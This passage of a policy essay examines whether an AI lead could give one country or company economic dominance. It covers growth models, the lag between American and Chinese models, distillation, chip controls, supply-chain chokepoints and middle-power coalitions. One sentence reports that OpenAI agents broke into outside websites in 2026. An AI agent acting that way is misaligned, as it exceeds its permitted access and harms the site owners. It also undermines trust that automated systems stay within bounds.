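Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the economy's size at the start and *t* is the time since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times the economy's current size. If *k* is 0.01 and time is in years, an economy of size 1 initially grows 1% a year, and one of size 2 initially grows 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
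|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it must stop being realistic some time before then. It can show how two economies diverge, but it can't be used to predict when they will.

The smaller economy in this example follows exactly the same path as the larger one, always 50 years behind, but the amount of growth in a 50-year period changes over time.

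Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. One reason for doubt is that slow tasks hold back fast ones. If AI did 80% of the work in an economy almost instantly, but the other 20% took as long as before and nothing could replace it, output could rise no more than fivefold. Robots might eventually do the slow tasks too, but building permits and drug trials would still take time. In Davidson's scenario, the leader comes to produce nearly all of the world's output only if output eventually doubles every couple of years. China's economy took about seven or eight years to double in its fastest decades.

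### Trade and the need to start above half

The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. If *k* is 0.01 and the American economy starts at size 1 and the rest of the world at size 3, the American share would fall below 5% within 30 years. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

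He thinks the United States could reach that level by leading on AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 72%, or China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8%, so it always had a far larger world to sell to, while a country with 72% of world output would have a small foreign market relative to its own output.

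A bloc could start above half without any such rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. That adds up to 50.5%, so losing any one of them would put the bloc below half. South Korea and Taiwan would add a couple of points. But the bloc's total is well below half if output is adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries. Members would also have to trust the others not to exclude them next, which the American cut-off of June 2026 made harder.

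### What a break in trade would cost

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. But a leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

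This reply assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else produces 40. If both sides lose two-thirds, the leader keeps its 60% share. If the others lose only one-third, they still produce about 27 units against the leader's 20, and the leader's share falls to 43%. A break would cut Americans off from Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, and everyone else off from American models and chip designs, and nobody knows which side would lose more.

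### Why copying could undo the argument

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century.

To prevent copying, the leading government would have to stop its own companies from selling to foreigners. When an American firm sells advanced equipment to a German one, both profit, but other German firms also learn something about how to make it, and the American seller has no reason to care about that.

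The United States will find it harder to keep its lead because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere, and AI is worth much more when combined with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. If several American companies competed to sell that advice, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. Banning such sales would cost the American companies a great deal of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

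Davidson can imagine a government making the effort if a small group seized power in the United States and set out to dominate the world, or if the United States and its allies united against authoritarian states. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it worked hard to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether the attempt would succeed.

A state with a much larger economy could not necessarily give other states orders, either. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, but both countries have nuclear weapons and neither obeys Washington. Davidson deliberately leaves out military questions, so his argument is more relevant to states without nuclear weapons, which include nearly all the likely dependents.

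### Making a temporary lead permanent

Growth must slow as technology approaches its physical limits. Followers could then catch up, ending the leader's dominance. Davidson describes how the leader might prevent this by using its temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology.

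But taking resources in proportion to size only preserves an existing lead. A country with 60% of world output would increase its share only if being first let it claim much more than 60% of what was available. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space. This part of the argument matters more for dominance over centuries than over the next few decades, unless growth becomes extremely fast.

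### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company outgrowing the rest of the world is possible but unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. By then AI would do far more mental work than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work. But output also depends on physical equipment, and Davidson estimates that the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of it, far too much for the company to buy.

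The company would have to build machines that build more machines. In his example, it acquires $1 trillion worth and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then. Even the starting sum is more than the roughly $764 billion that Goldman Sachs projected the five largest American cloud companies would together invest in 2026, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

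Davidson himself estimates that physical equipment would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that speed, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the company might have much better AI by the time the race began, which makes faster doubling more plausible. A company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could refuse any sale that helped competitors. But its own government would have to let it acquire enough industrial capacity to threaten the state, which is hard to imagine given how quickly the American developers obeyed in June 2026.

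### How far behind are the followers?

A country's lead in AI can be measured by how long ago its best models were as good as its rival's are now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. American companies have made every model at the top of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, put the gap at six and a half months in December 2026.

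The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, compared with three months on average from 2023 to late 2025. Epoch AI gets the four-month figure by counting an open-weight model as caught up when the older closed model is not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI suspects the true gap is larger, since open-weight models do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models.

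The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called probably the best open-weight model at the time. It matched the overall ability of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

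How far GLM-5.2 trails the American models depends on the test. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, it scored 75%, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 90% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. On a private test that CAISI gave the models, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the two American models scored 78% and 80%. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because GLM-5.2's developers could not have prepared for it. The private test may also be harder, and harder tests separate good models more clearly.

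### The gap in hacking ability

Cyber tasks matter more than most for power over other states, because attackers and defenders compete directly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on cyber tasks in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate exercises, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, of which AISI has fewer. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

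But AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models at designing web pages and cost less. However, when the two governments jointly tested how well models could attack a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. CAISI (2026) also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

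Both reports can be right, because a model can be excellent at web design and mediocre at hacking. But the headline about an erased lead was wrong as a general claim. By October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That figure and AISI's come from different tests, so they don't prove that the gap widened over the summer, but they are fairly good evidence that it didn't close.

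All the open-weight models in these government tests are Chinese, so their gap to the frontier shows how far behind a state would be if it used free Chinese models, not if it had to train its own. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, most other countries would be much further behind than six months.

### How followers catch up

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that produced the answers, though the developer still needs a decent model to start with and chips to train it. Companies can ban customers who seem to be distilling their models, but a competitor's questions are hard to tell from an ordinary customer's.

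A follower that uses distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, can copy only the abilities that the stronger model displays. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many dangerous requests, which leaves competitors fewer good examples of hacking to learn from. If so, a leader can protect its most dangerous abilities better than its ordinary ones.

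Theft is faster, because a spy or hacker who copied a model's files would have the whole model at once. The thief would catch up with the leader, then fall behind again as the leader trained better models, unless the thief could also do good research and had enough chips.

Developers also rediscover one another's methods. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and published a graph in which its scores rose with the time it spent thinking. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because competitors learned from it which approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. China has plenty of people who can do this work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, and more of them are staying, according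 to 80,000 Hours.

Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation cuts the United States' lead over China roughly in half. The institute estimates that the United States uses about 16 times as much computing power for training as China does, which by itself would give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

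That conclusion is shaky. Talented researchers, published papers or uncounted chips could also explain the missing six and a half months. The result also depends on the ratio of 16. A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months only if the effective computing power behind the best models grows about 13-fold a year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. Epoch AI's estimates of where the world's chips are suggest an American advantage of only about seven to one. At the same growth rate, that would be worth about nine months, leaving much less for distillation to explain.

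### What chip controls have slowed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has contributed to a shortage of computing power there. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But both companies are small, and lack of money also limits them. Chinese-made chips have not yet made up for the shortage. A large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

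The controls have not produced a steadily growing gap between the models. Chinese developers have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, and were still about that far behind at the end of 2026. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, since China might have caught up without them. But Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips through smuggling and by renting them in foreign data centres. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

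By November 2026 the pressure showed signs of increasing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes a possible lag of up to nine months to export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would still be within the range of the past few years.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both chip smuggling and distillation. The company would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its estimate deserves some caution. On the Institute for Progress's figures, ending distillation would be enough for a lead of about 13 months. But extra computing power extends the lead by less as the American advantage in computing power grows. Doubling that advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would add only about three months, and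 a 24-month lead would require an advantage of around 170-fold.

It is also unclear how large a lead American officials want. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer.

### A fixed lag when progress speeds up

A follower that stays seven months behind falls further behind in ability if progress accelerates. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, so seven months of recent progress equals about 13 months at the earlier pace. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete sped up by only 40%, which would make seven months equal to about ten.

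If two economies follow the same growth path, with one *L* years behind, and output doubles every *D* years, the leader's economy is 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as large. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy starts 50% larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If output later doubled every two years, the same 14-year lead would make its economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

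But AI developers are months apart, not 14 years. The table shows what a six-month lag would be worth if it carried over to the whole economy.

| Output doubles every | Leader's economy compared with follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times as large |
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead would hardly matter at any growth rate the world has seen. It would give the leader a useful but limited advantage if output doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for physical equipment soon after AGI. Such a short lead would bring overwhelming economic dominance only if output doubled every month or two. Military and cyber power could diverge sooner, because a side slightly better at finding software weaknesses might disable its opponent's defences.

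### Would AI-run research leak less?

The lag might also change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues that technology spreads only as fast as people can buy a new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and build a factory. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, those steps would still take about as long as before, and a copy would be obsolete by the time it was ready. A six-month lead would then be worth 50 years of ordinary progress.

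He also expects fewer secrets to leak. Thousands of employees now know something valuable, and they talk to friends, change jobs or occasionally spy. If AI systems did the research inside a data centre, few people would understand it well enough to give it away, and a foreign government could not recruit a spy among the researchers.

Some of this is persuasive, since job changes and conversations do spread a lot of knowledge between AI companies, and automation would reduce both. But a company run by AI would keep nearly everything it knew in files on its own servers, so leaks might become rarer but far more damaging. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside websites in 2026 also make it hard to assume that automated researchers would keep secrets reliably.

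The followers would also have AI to help them copy. Copying a product is usually easier than inventing it, because the copier knows that it works and can study an example. If a six-month lag made the followers' AI only slightly worse, they could probably keep up. If progress were so fast that the same lag left their AI hopelessly outclassed, Kokotajlo would probably be right for as long as that speed lasted. Research would eventually slow down, perhaps because new ideas became too hard to find, and the followers' AI would start to catch up. The leader would then keep its position only if it had already turned its advantage into factories, weapons or control of resources. Nobody has yet automated research to this degree, so there is no direct evidence about how long the fast progress would last.

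Secrecy also conflicts with power that comes from dependence. A coalition can't threaten to withdraw an AI service that nobody uses, so it has to sell good models abroad, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips. But every model it sells also gives competitors outputs to train on. It could keep its best models for itself and sell older ones, but then customers would have less to lose if it cut them off. If the models it sold were six months behind its best, and free models were no further behind, few governments would fear losing access to the paid ones.

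## What bargaining power do dependent states have?

Like Hirschman, the American sociologist Richard Emerson traced power to dependence. His *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) equates B's power over A with A's dependence on B. Emerson concluded that the weaker party has exactly four ways to improve its position. It can reduce its own need for the good, find other suppliers, give the stronger party more reason to want what it offers in return, or join with others so that the stronger party can't get that offering elsewhere.

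Scott and Davis's textbook on organisations points out that, in this theory, two parties can both gain power over each other as they become more interdependent. A state that adopts American AI everywhere becomes easier to threaten, but it may be safer overall if American companies come to depend on its factories or chipmaking machines.

### Needing AI less

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave any outside computing service that supports a critical function, either by switching provider or by doing the work themselves. Legislators were thinking of outages and failing suppliers, but these plans also make banks and insurers less vulnerable if a foreign government threatens to withdraw an AI service, without requiring them to use less AI.

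Governments could do something similar by separating tasks that need a frontier model from those for which "good enough" AI will do. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls this distinction critical and often unresolved in national AI plans. Keeping an exit plan usable also costs money. A tax office, for example, needs staff who can still process returns without the model, and it has to test them from time to time.

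Dependent states would struggle to do without AI for some purposes. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Import Imperatives* that attackers will get nearly the best AI by stealing models, bypassing safeguards, or using open-weight releases. A country could do without AI in its passport offices, but it would probably need AI in its cyber defences against these attackers. As AI improves, companies that abstain will also lose more customers to those that use it.

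### Finding other suppliers

Ukraine is building its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. In a Tony Blair Institute report on open-source AI, the Ukrainian side justifies the choice by defining sovereignty as owning the layer in which a country adapts a model to its own needs. Using an open-weight model protects Ukraine from a sudden cut-off, but it could slowly fall behind if Google stops publishing new versions.

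Switching to a new model does not help a dependent state much if the old supplier still controls the infrastructure the model runs on. According to Alemanno's *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, American companies have about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European companies have 15%. If a French model runs in an American data centre, Washington can still interfere with it by giving orders to the data centre's owner. Alemanno also describes how the International Criminal Court began to diversify only after American sanctions had cut off judges and prosecutors from their bank cards and digital accounts. The court is now replacing Microsoft Office with a European open-source suite.

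China is the obvious second supplier for countries outside the American alliances. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht expects it to approach governments that have neglected to secure computing power and offer to build everything for them, which would lock them into Chinese systems. Poorer states may find it hard to leave either an American or a Chinese supplier. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a Latin American country that would risk its financing, technical support and future updates all at once if it challenged its AI supplier. To switch suppliers, such a country would need a new lender as well as a new model.

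Investing in AI gives dependent states less bargaining power than one might expect. Gulf sovereign wealth funds invested more than $23 billion in AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). But the article identifies jurisdiction as the chokepoint, because a state with legal authority over a company has authority over its models wherever they run. An American AI company remains subject to American law even if a Gulf fund buys part of it. Chatham House adds that the United Arab Emirates' investments help the United States reinforce its global dominance.

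Still, a state can get better terms by threatening to switch suppliers, even if it never does. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a group of middle powers could answer American pressure by threatening to move to open-weight models or to chips with an open European design. The threat would be credible only if they had working copies of the alternative and people who knew how to run it. AI may make switching easier, since coding agents can already do much of the tedious work of moving software between systems. But if an AI system spends years learning how an office works and the supplier keeps that knowledge, switching may become harder.

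### Making the supplier need its customer

Taiwan's government requires TSMC to use its newest manufacturing processes at home before it uses them abroad. The rule gives the United States a reason to keep caring what happens to the island, no matter how many factories TSMC builds in Arizona.

States without a company like TSMC have to create their own bargaining power, and Forethought suggests three ways to do so. A middle power could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, adopt AI so widely that American AI companies would lose a lot of revenue by cutting the country off, or buy large stakes in those companies once they are listed.

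Each of these proposals has a weakness. A host country can seize a data centre on its soil, but the data centre would then get no new chips or models. Wide adoption makes a cut-off more damaging to both sides, but usually far more so to the customer, as Bulgaria's trade with Germany did in the 1930s. Shareholders can't block export controls, even if they can vote out a chief executive. Still, the proposals give AI companies a reason to lobby Washington on their customers' behalf, and American technology executives lobbied for the models' return during the cut-off of June 2026.

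Leicht thought in 2025 that commercial ties of this kind would be enough only while AI remained mainly a civilian technology. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he argues that governments would also need strategic leverage once security agencies began to guard the best systems. Such leverage exists in four places in the chip supply chain.

### Machines, chips, memory and materials

ASML needed nearly two decades and more than €6 billion to develop extreme ultraviolet scanners. A competitor would know that the method works, but would still have to learn to make thousands of precise parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first working chip. Five to ten years therefore seems a fair guess for how long a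 determined great power would need to develop its own scanners.

The Dutch government could refuse export licences for ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking scanners, as it has done for China since 2019 under American pressure. But ASML sells most of them to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands could hurt American AI developers only by first cutting off two other dependent states. Scanners already in use would keep printing chips for years unless ASML also stopped servicing them. The United States could retaliate by stopping production of new scanners, because ASML makes their light sources in San Diego. A full confrontation would probably ruin ASML, which is the source of the Netherlands' leverage.

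Taiwan could do harm much faster. If TSMC stopped deliveries, AI developers would notice within weeks, and nobody could replace most of that output for many years. TSMC itself took about three and a half years to go from groundbreaking to volume production at its first advanced factory in Arizona. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese attack, so it can't easily threaten the United States. In September 2025 it did restrict chip exports to a weaker country, South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later, when South Africa asked for talks.

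South Korea's memory chips are easier to replace, because the third supplier, Micron, is American. Micron could not fill the gap at once, since a new memory factory takes two to four years to build and reach full production. But South Korea would also suffer in the meantime. Chips brought in about a quarter of its export earnings in 2025, its companies need American permission to equip their large factories in China, and some 28,500 American troops help defend it against North Korea.

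Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that lets a scanner print a pattern on silicon. It spoils within months, so chipmakers can't stockpile enough to last through a long embargo. Like gallium, it makes up very little of a chip's cost, so Japan would lose little revenue by refusing to sell.

Japan has also tried to gain leverage by restricting supplies. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japan never imposed a full embargo, and production in South Korea continued. South Korean companies made more of one chemical themselves and bought photoresist from a plant in Belgium, while the Japanese exporters lost sales. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president who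 wanted better relations offered to pay the victims from a Korean fund. Japan got some of what it wanted, but this took nearly four years and happened mainly because South Korea had elected a new president.

| Input | Rough time to replace most of it | When buyers feel a refusal | What the holder would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch scanners | 5 to 10 years | After a year or more, sooner without servicing | Its supply of American light sources |
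| Taiwanese chips | 5 to 10 years | Within weeks | American protection against China |
| Korean memory | 2 to 4 years | Within weeks | Export earnings, factory permits, American troops |
| Japanese photoresist | 2 to 5 years | Within months | The American alliance, lost customers |

The times are estimates based on how long comparable factories and machines took to build, and a government in an emergency might be faster. All four holders could cause serious damage before anyone replaced what they supply, but all four depend on the United States for defence, and one also needs American parts. They would be foolish to withhold supplies over a tariff, but they might well do so if Washington cut off their hospitals and banks, because they would then have much less to lose. Their leverage is therefore better for deterring an extreme threat than for winning an ordinary dispute. It helps Portugal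 or Kenya only if a holder is willing to use it on their behalf.

### China's rare-earth controls as a test

In 2025 China showed that a state that controls a chokepoint can force even the United States to make concessions. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Car makers use these magnets in motors, pumps and window mechanisms. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had to stop work at its Chicago factory for a week.

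The United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software to China, among other things. In June the two sides met in London and agreed to relax both sets of restrictions. On 9 October, after a new American rule extended export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much broader controls of its own. They would have covered products made anywhere in the world with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and China would have reviewed licence applications for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. Three weeks later he met Xi, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. The United States also cut one of its existing tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%, while China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

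Withholding rare earths and magnets was a clear success for China, although falling markets and unhappy farmers also put pressure on the United States. A dependent state could not easily do the same. These goods bring in well under 1% of China's export earnings, so China loses little by refusing to sell them. China also has nuclear weapons, does not need American protection, can force its companies to comply, and had other ways to hurt the United States if the dispute grew.

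The same leverage works more easily against weaker countries. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists China's near-monopoly on rare-earth supply chains among the ways great powers coerce other states. In 2025, European and Indian car makers ran short of magnets too, although their governments had no part in the tariff dispute.

The Netherlands has the world's only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking scanners, but that autumn it still had to retreat in a dispute with China over chips that cost a few cents. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared that the owner was moving technology to China. China then blocked exports of the simple chips that Nexperia finishes there. Car makers across Europe warned of stoppages, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

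Using such a lever also encourages the target to find other sources of supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But finding replacements is slow. After China held back rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian mining company and built up stocks. More than a decade later, China still supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earths, down from about 90%. A well-placed chokepoint can evidently last ten or fifteen years after its holder uses it.

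### Why joining forces is hard

Countries that are weak on their own could together build an alternative or agree to refuse supplies. Suppose ten states are considering a joint AI project that needs at least six members. Each member gains 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and a state that stays out gets 0.

Two outcomes are stable. If all ten states join, no state wants to leave, because it would then get 0 instead of 2. If none join, no state wants to go first, because a lone member would lose 1. All ten prefer the first outcome, but they can remain stuck in the second indefinitely.

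A state should join if it thinks the chance of success is above one in three. Suppose it believes that each of the other nine will join with the same probability, independently of the rest. It needs five of them, so it should join if it thinks that probability is above about 43%. If each of the others is 60% likely to join, the project has a 73% chance of success, but if each is 30% likely, the chance is only 10%, so a few governments could cause the project to fail by expressing doubts in public.

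A dominant power that wants to break up a bloc of ten has to make five members leave. It must pay each of them more than 2, or more than 10 in total, if they all expect the project to succeed, but nothing if they all expect it to fail.

The dominant power may not have to pay even when members expect success. Suppose it promises six members slightly more than 2 each for leaving, on condition that at least five of the other nine states stay. Whatever the others do, a member that believes the promise does better by leaving. If five or more others stay, it gets more than its membership was worth, and if fewer stay, it avoids a loss of 1. So all six leave, and because only four states remain, the condition is not met and the dominant power owes nothing. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed a similar trick for influencing committees in *Bribing Voters* (2007).

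The bloc can defend itself with deposits. If each member deposits 3 at the start and forfeits it by leaving, a member that expects the project to fail still prefers to stay, since it would lose only 1 from the failure. The conditional promise then stops working, and the price of breaking the bloc rises from 10 to 25. To get states to sign, the agreement could require no deposits until six have signed, as many treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications. A state would then risk very little by signing early, unless the dominant power punished it for trying.

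Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, takes much the same view of a joint effort to build frontier AI. He expects the United States to offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse, so he wants members to commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance. He expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because all three want American security guarantees. The states he considers most reluctant to join include two of the four that have the most bargaining power.

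The United States already makes attractive offers to individual countries. Through its AI Export Program, it promises to connect partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology and to help with financing, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. The United States has also signed separate agreements with India and Japan. These offers aim mainly to sell American products and keep out Chinese ones, but a state that accepts one also has less reason to build an alternative with other states.

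Other middle powers did little to help Brazil in 2025 when Trump imposed 50% tariffs on it over the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Most American allies said nothing (Taipei Times, 2026). Brazil did not give in. Its supreme court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and in November Trump lifted the extra tariffs on coffee and beef, which American shoppers had been paying. Brazil could resist alone because it had other customers and sold things that Americans wanted. A country that needed American AI to run its power grid would have found it much harder to resist.

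### Which joint projects have money and compute?

The largest European plan is the AI Gigafactories programme, which ECFR describes as a €20 billion investment in facilities for up to 100,000 advanced chips. That sum is about 3% of what Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. If each chip had the computing power of two and a half H100s, 100,000 of them would provide about 15% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. In May 2026, Leicht told a panel that investment in the gigafactories lagged behind American levels and relied more on public money and cautious investors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026).

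Europe has one large joint supercomputer running, JUPITER, which opened in western Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU and Germany paid about €500 million for it. Scientists from many fields share it, and it is far too small to train a model that could compete with the best American ones.

Other projects are national or still looking for funds. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract public and private money, with the backing of 30 leading researchers. Britain has opened a public AI supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and Canada has set aside C$2 billion for public and private computing capacity. ECFR proposes that Europe, Britain and Canada share access to such facilities, but so far each country mainly serves its own researchers.

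Almost all these plans depend on American chips, so the United States could stop or delay them by refusing export licences. The plans therefore protect their users from losing access to a hosted model, but not from a determined effort to keep those users behind.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that existing and planned capacity outside the United States and China would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years if governments coordinated it, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than these two. But many of them already work for American companies, which pay extremely well, and a country has little claim on a researcher who left twenty years ago.

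Supporters of pooling often mention Airbus, as the Hindustan Times article does. European governments paid for Airbus to develop its first airliner around 1970, when American companies dominated the market. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, so the effort succeeded but took about three decades. Airbus's first aircraft used American engines, and the United States never tried to stop it from buying them. Leicht expects Washington to be less tolerant of a rival frontier AI project. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview from June 2026, he says it might respond with tariffs, a halt to intelligence sharing and a ban on Nvidia chips. The project's members would then have to threaten to withhold inputs such as ASML's machines.

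### Integrate, refuse or pool?

Writers on middle powers disagree about which of these methods to prioritise. Leicht has proposed joint ventures in which American companies supply the models and Europe supplies the factories, structured so that neither side could leave without losing a great deal. European manufacturers have knowledge and data that American developers lack, and those developers have trouble building enough data centres at home.

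Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, calls this surrender. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) argues that the proposal would move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. Her main argument, developed in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), is that a manufacturer that has connected one company's model to all its processes, prices and correspondence can no longer leave, so it has to accept whatever terms the company offers later. She does not expect a contract to help, because almost no long-term contract survives a change of circumstances. She also points to Europe's experience with app stores and search engines, which were supposed to share their profits fairly with the businesses that relied on them.

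A simple bargaining model shows where the two disagree. Suppose a factory and an AI company can earn 100 together, and each gets the value of its outside option plus half of whatever remains. Before they integrate, the factory could earn 40 with an open-weight model and the AI company could earn 20 with another customer. That leaves 40 to split, so the factory gets 60 and the AI company gets 40.

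| Situation | Factory's outside option | AI company's outside option | Factory gets | AI company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the factory becomes dependent | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Both become dependent | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |

Leicht's proposal depends on something like the last row, in which the AI company has no alternative either. Caffarra expects the middle row. She is probably right about a typical factory, since an AI company can replace one customer among thousands, while the customer can't quickly replace the model that runs its production. Leicht's case is stronger for an industry that negotiates together, or for a firm like ASML that the AI company needs for other reasons. Even a factory that lost bargaining power might benefit if integration made the total much larger than 100.

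After the June cut-off, Leicht wrote in *The Moonshot* that no rational economic incentive truly binds an administration of this kind, though he still thought mutual dependence offered the best hope. The cut-off supports Caffarra's distrust of promises. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but none of those arrangements kept the model running.

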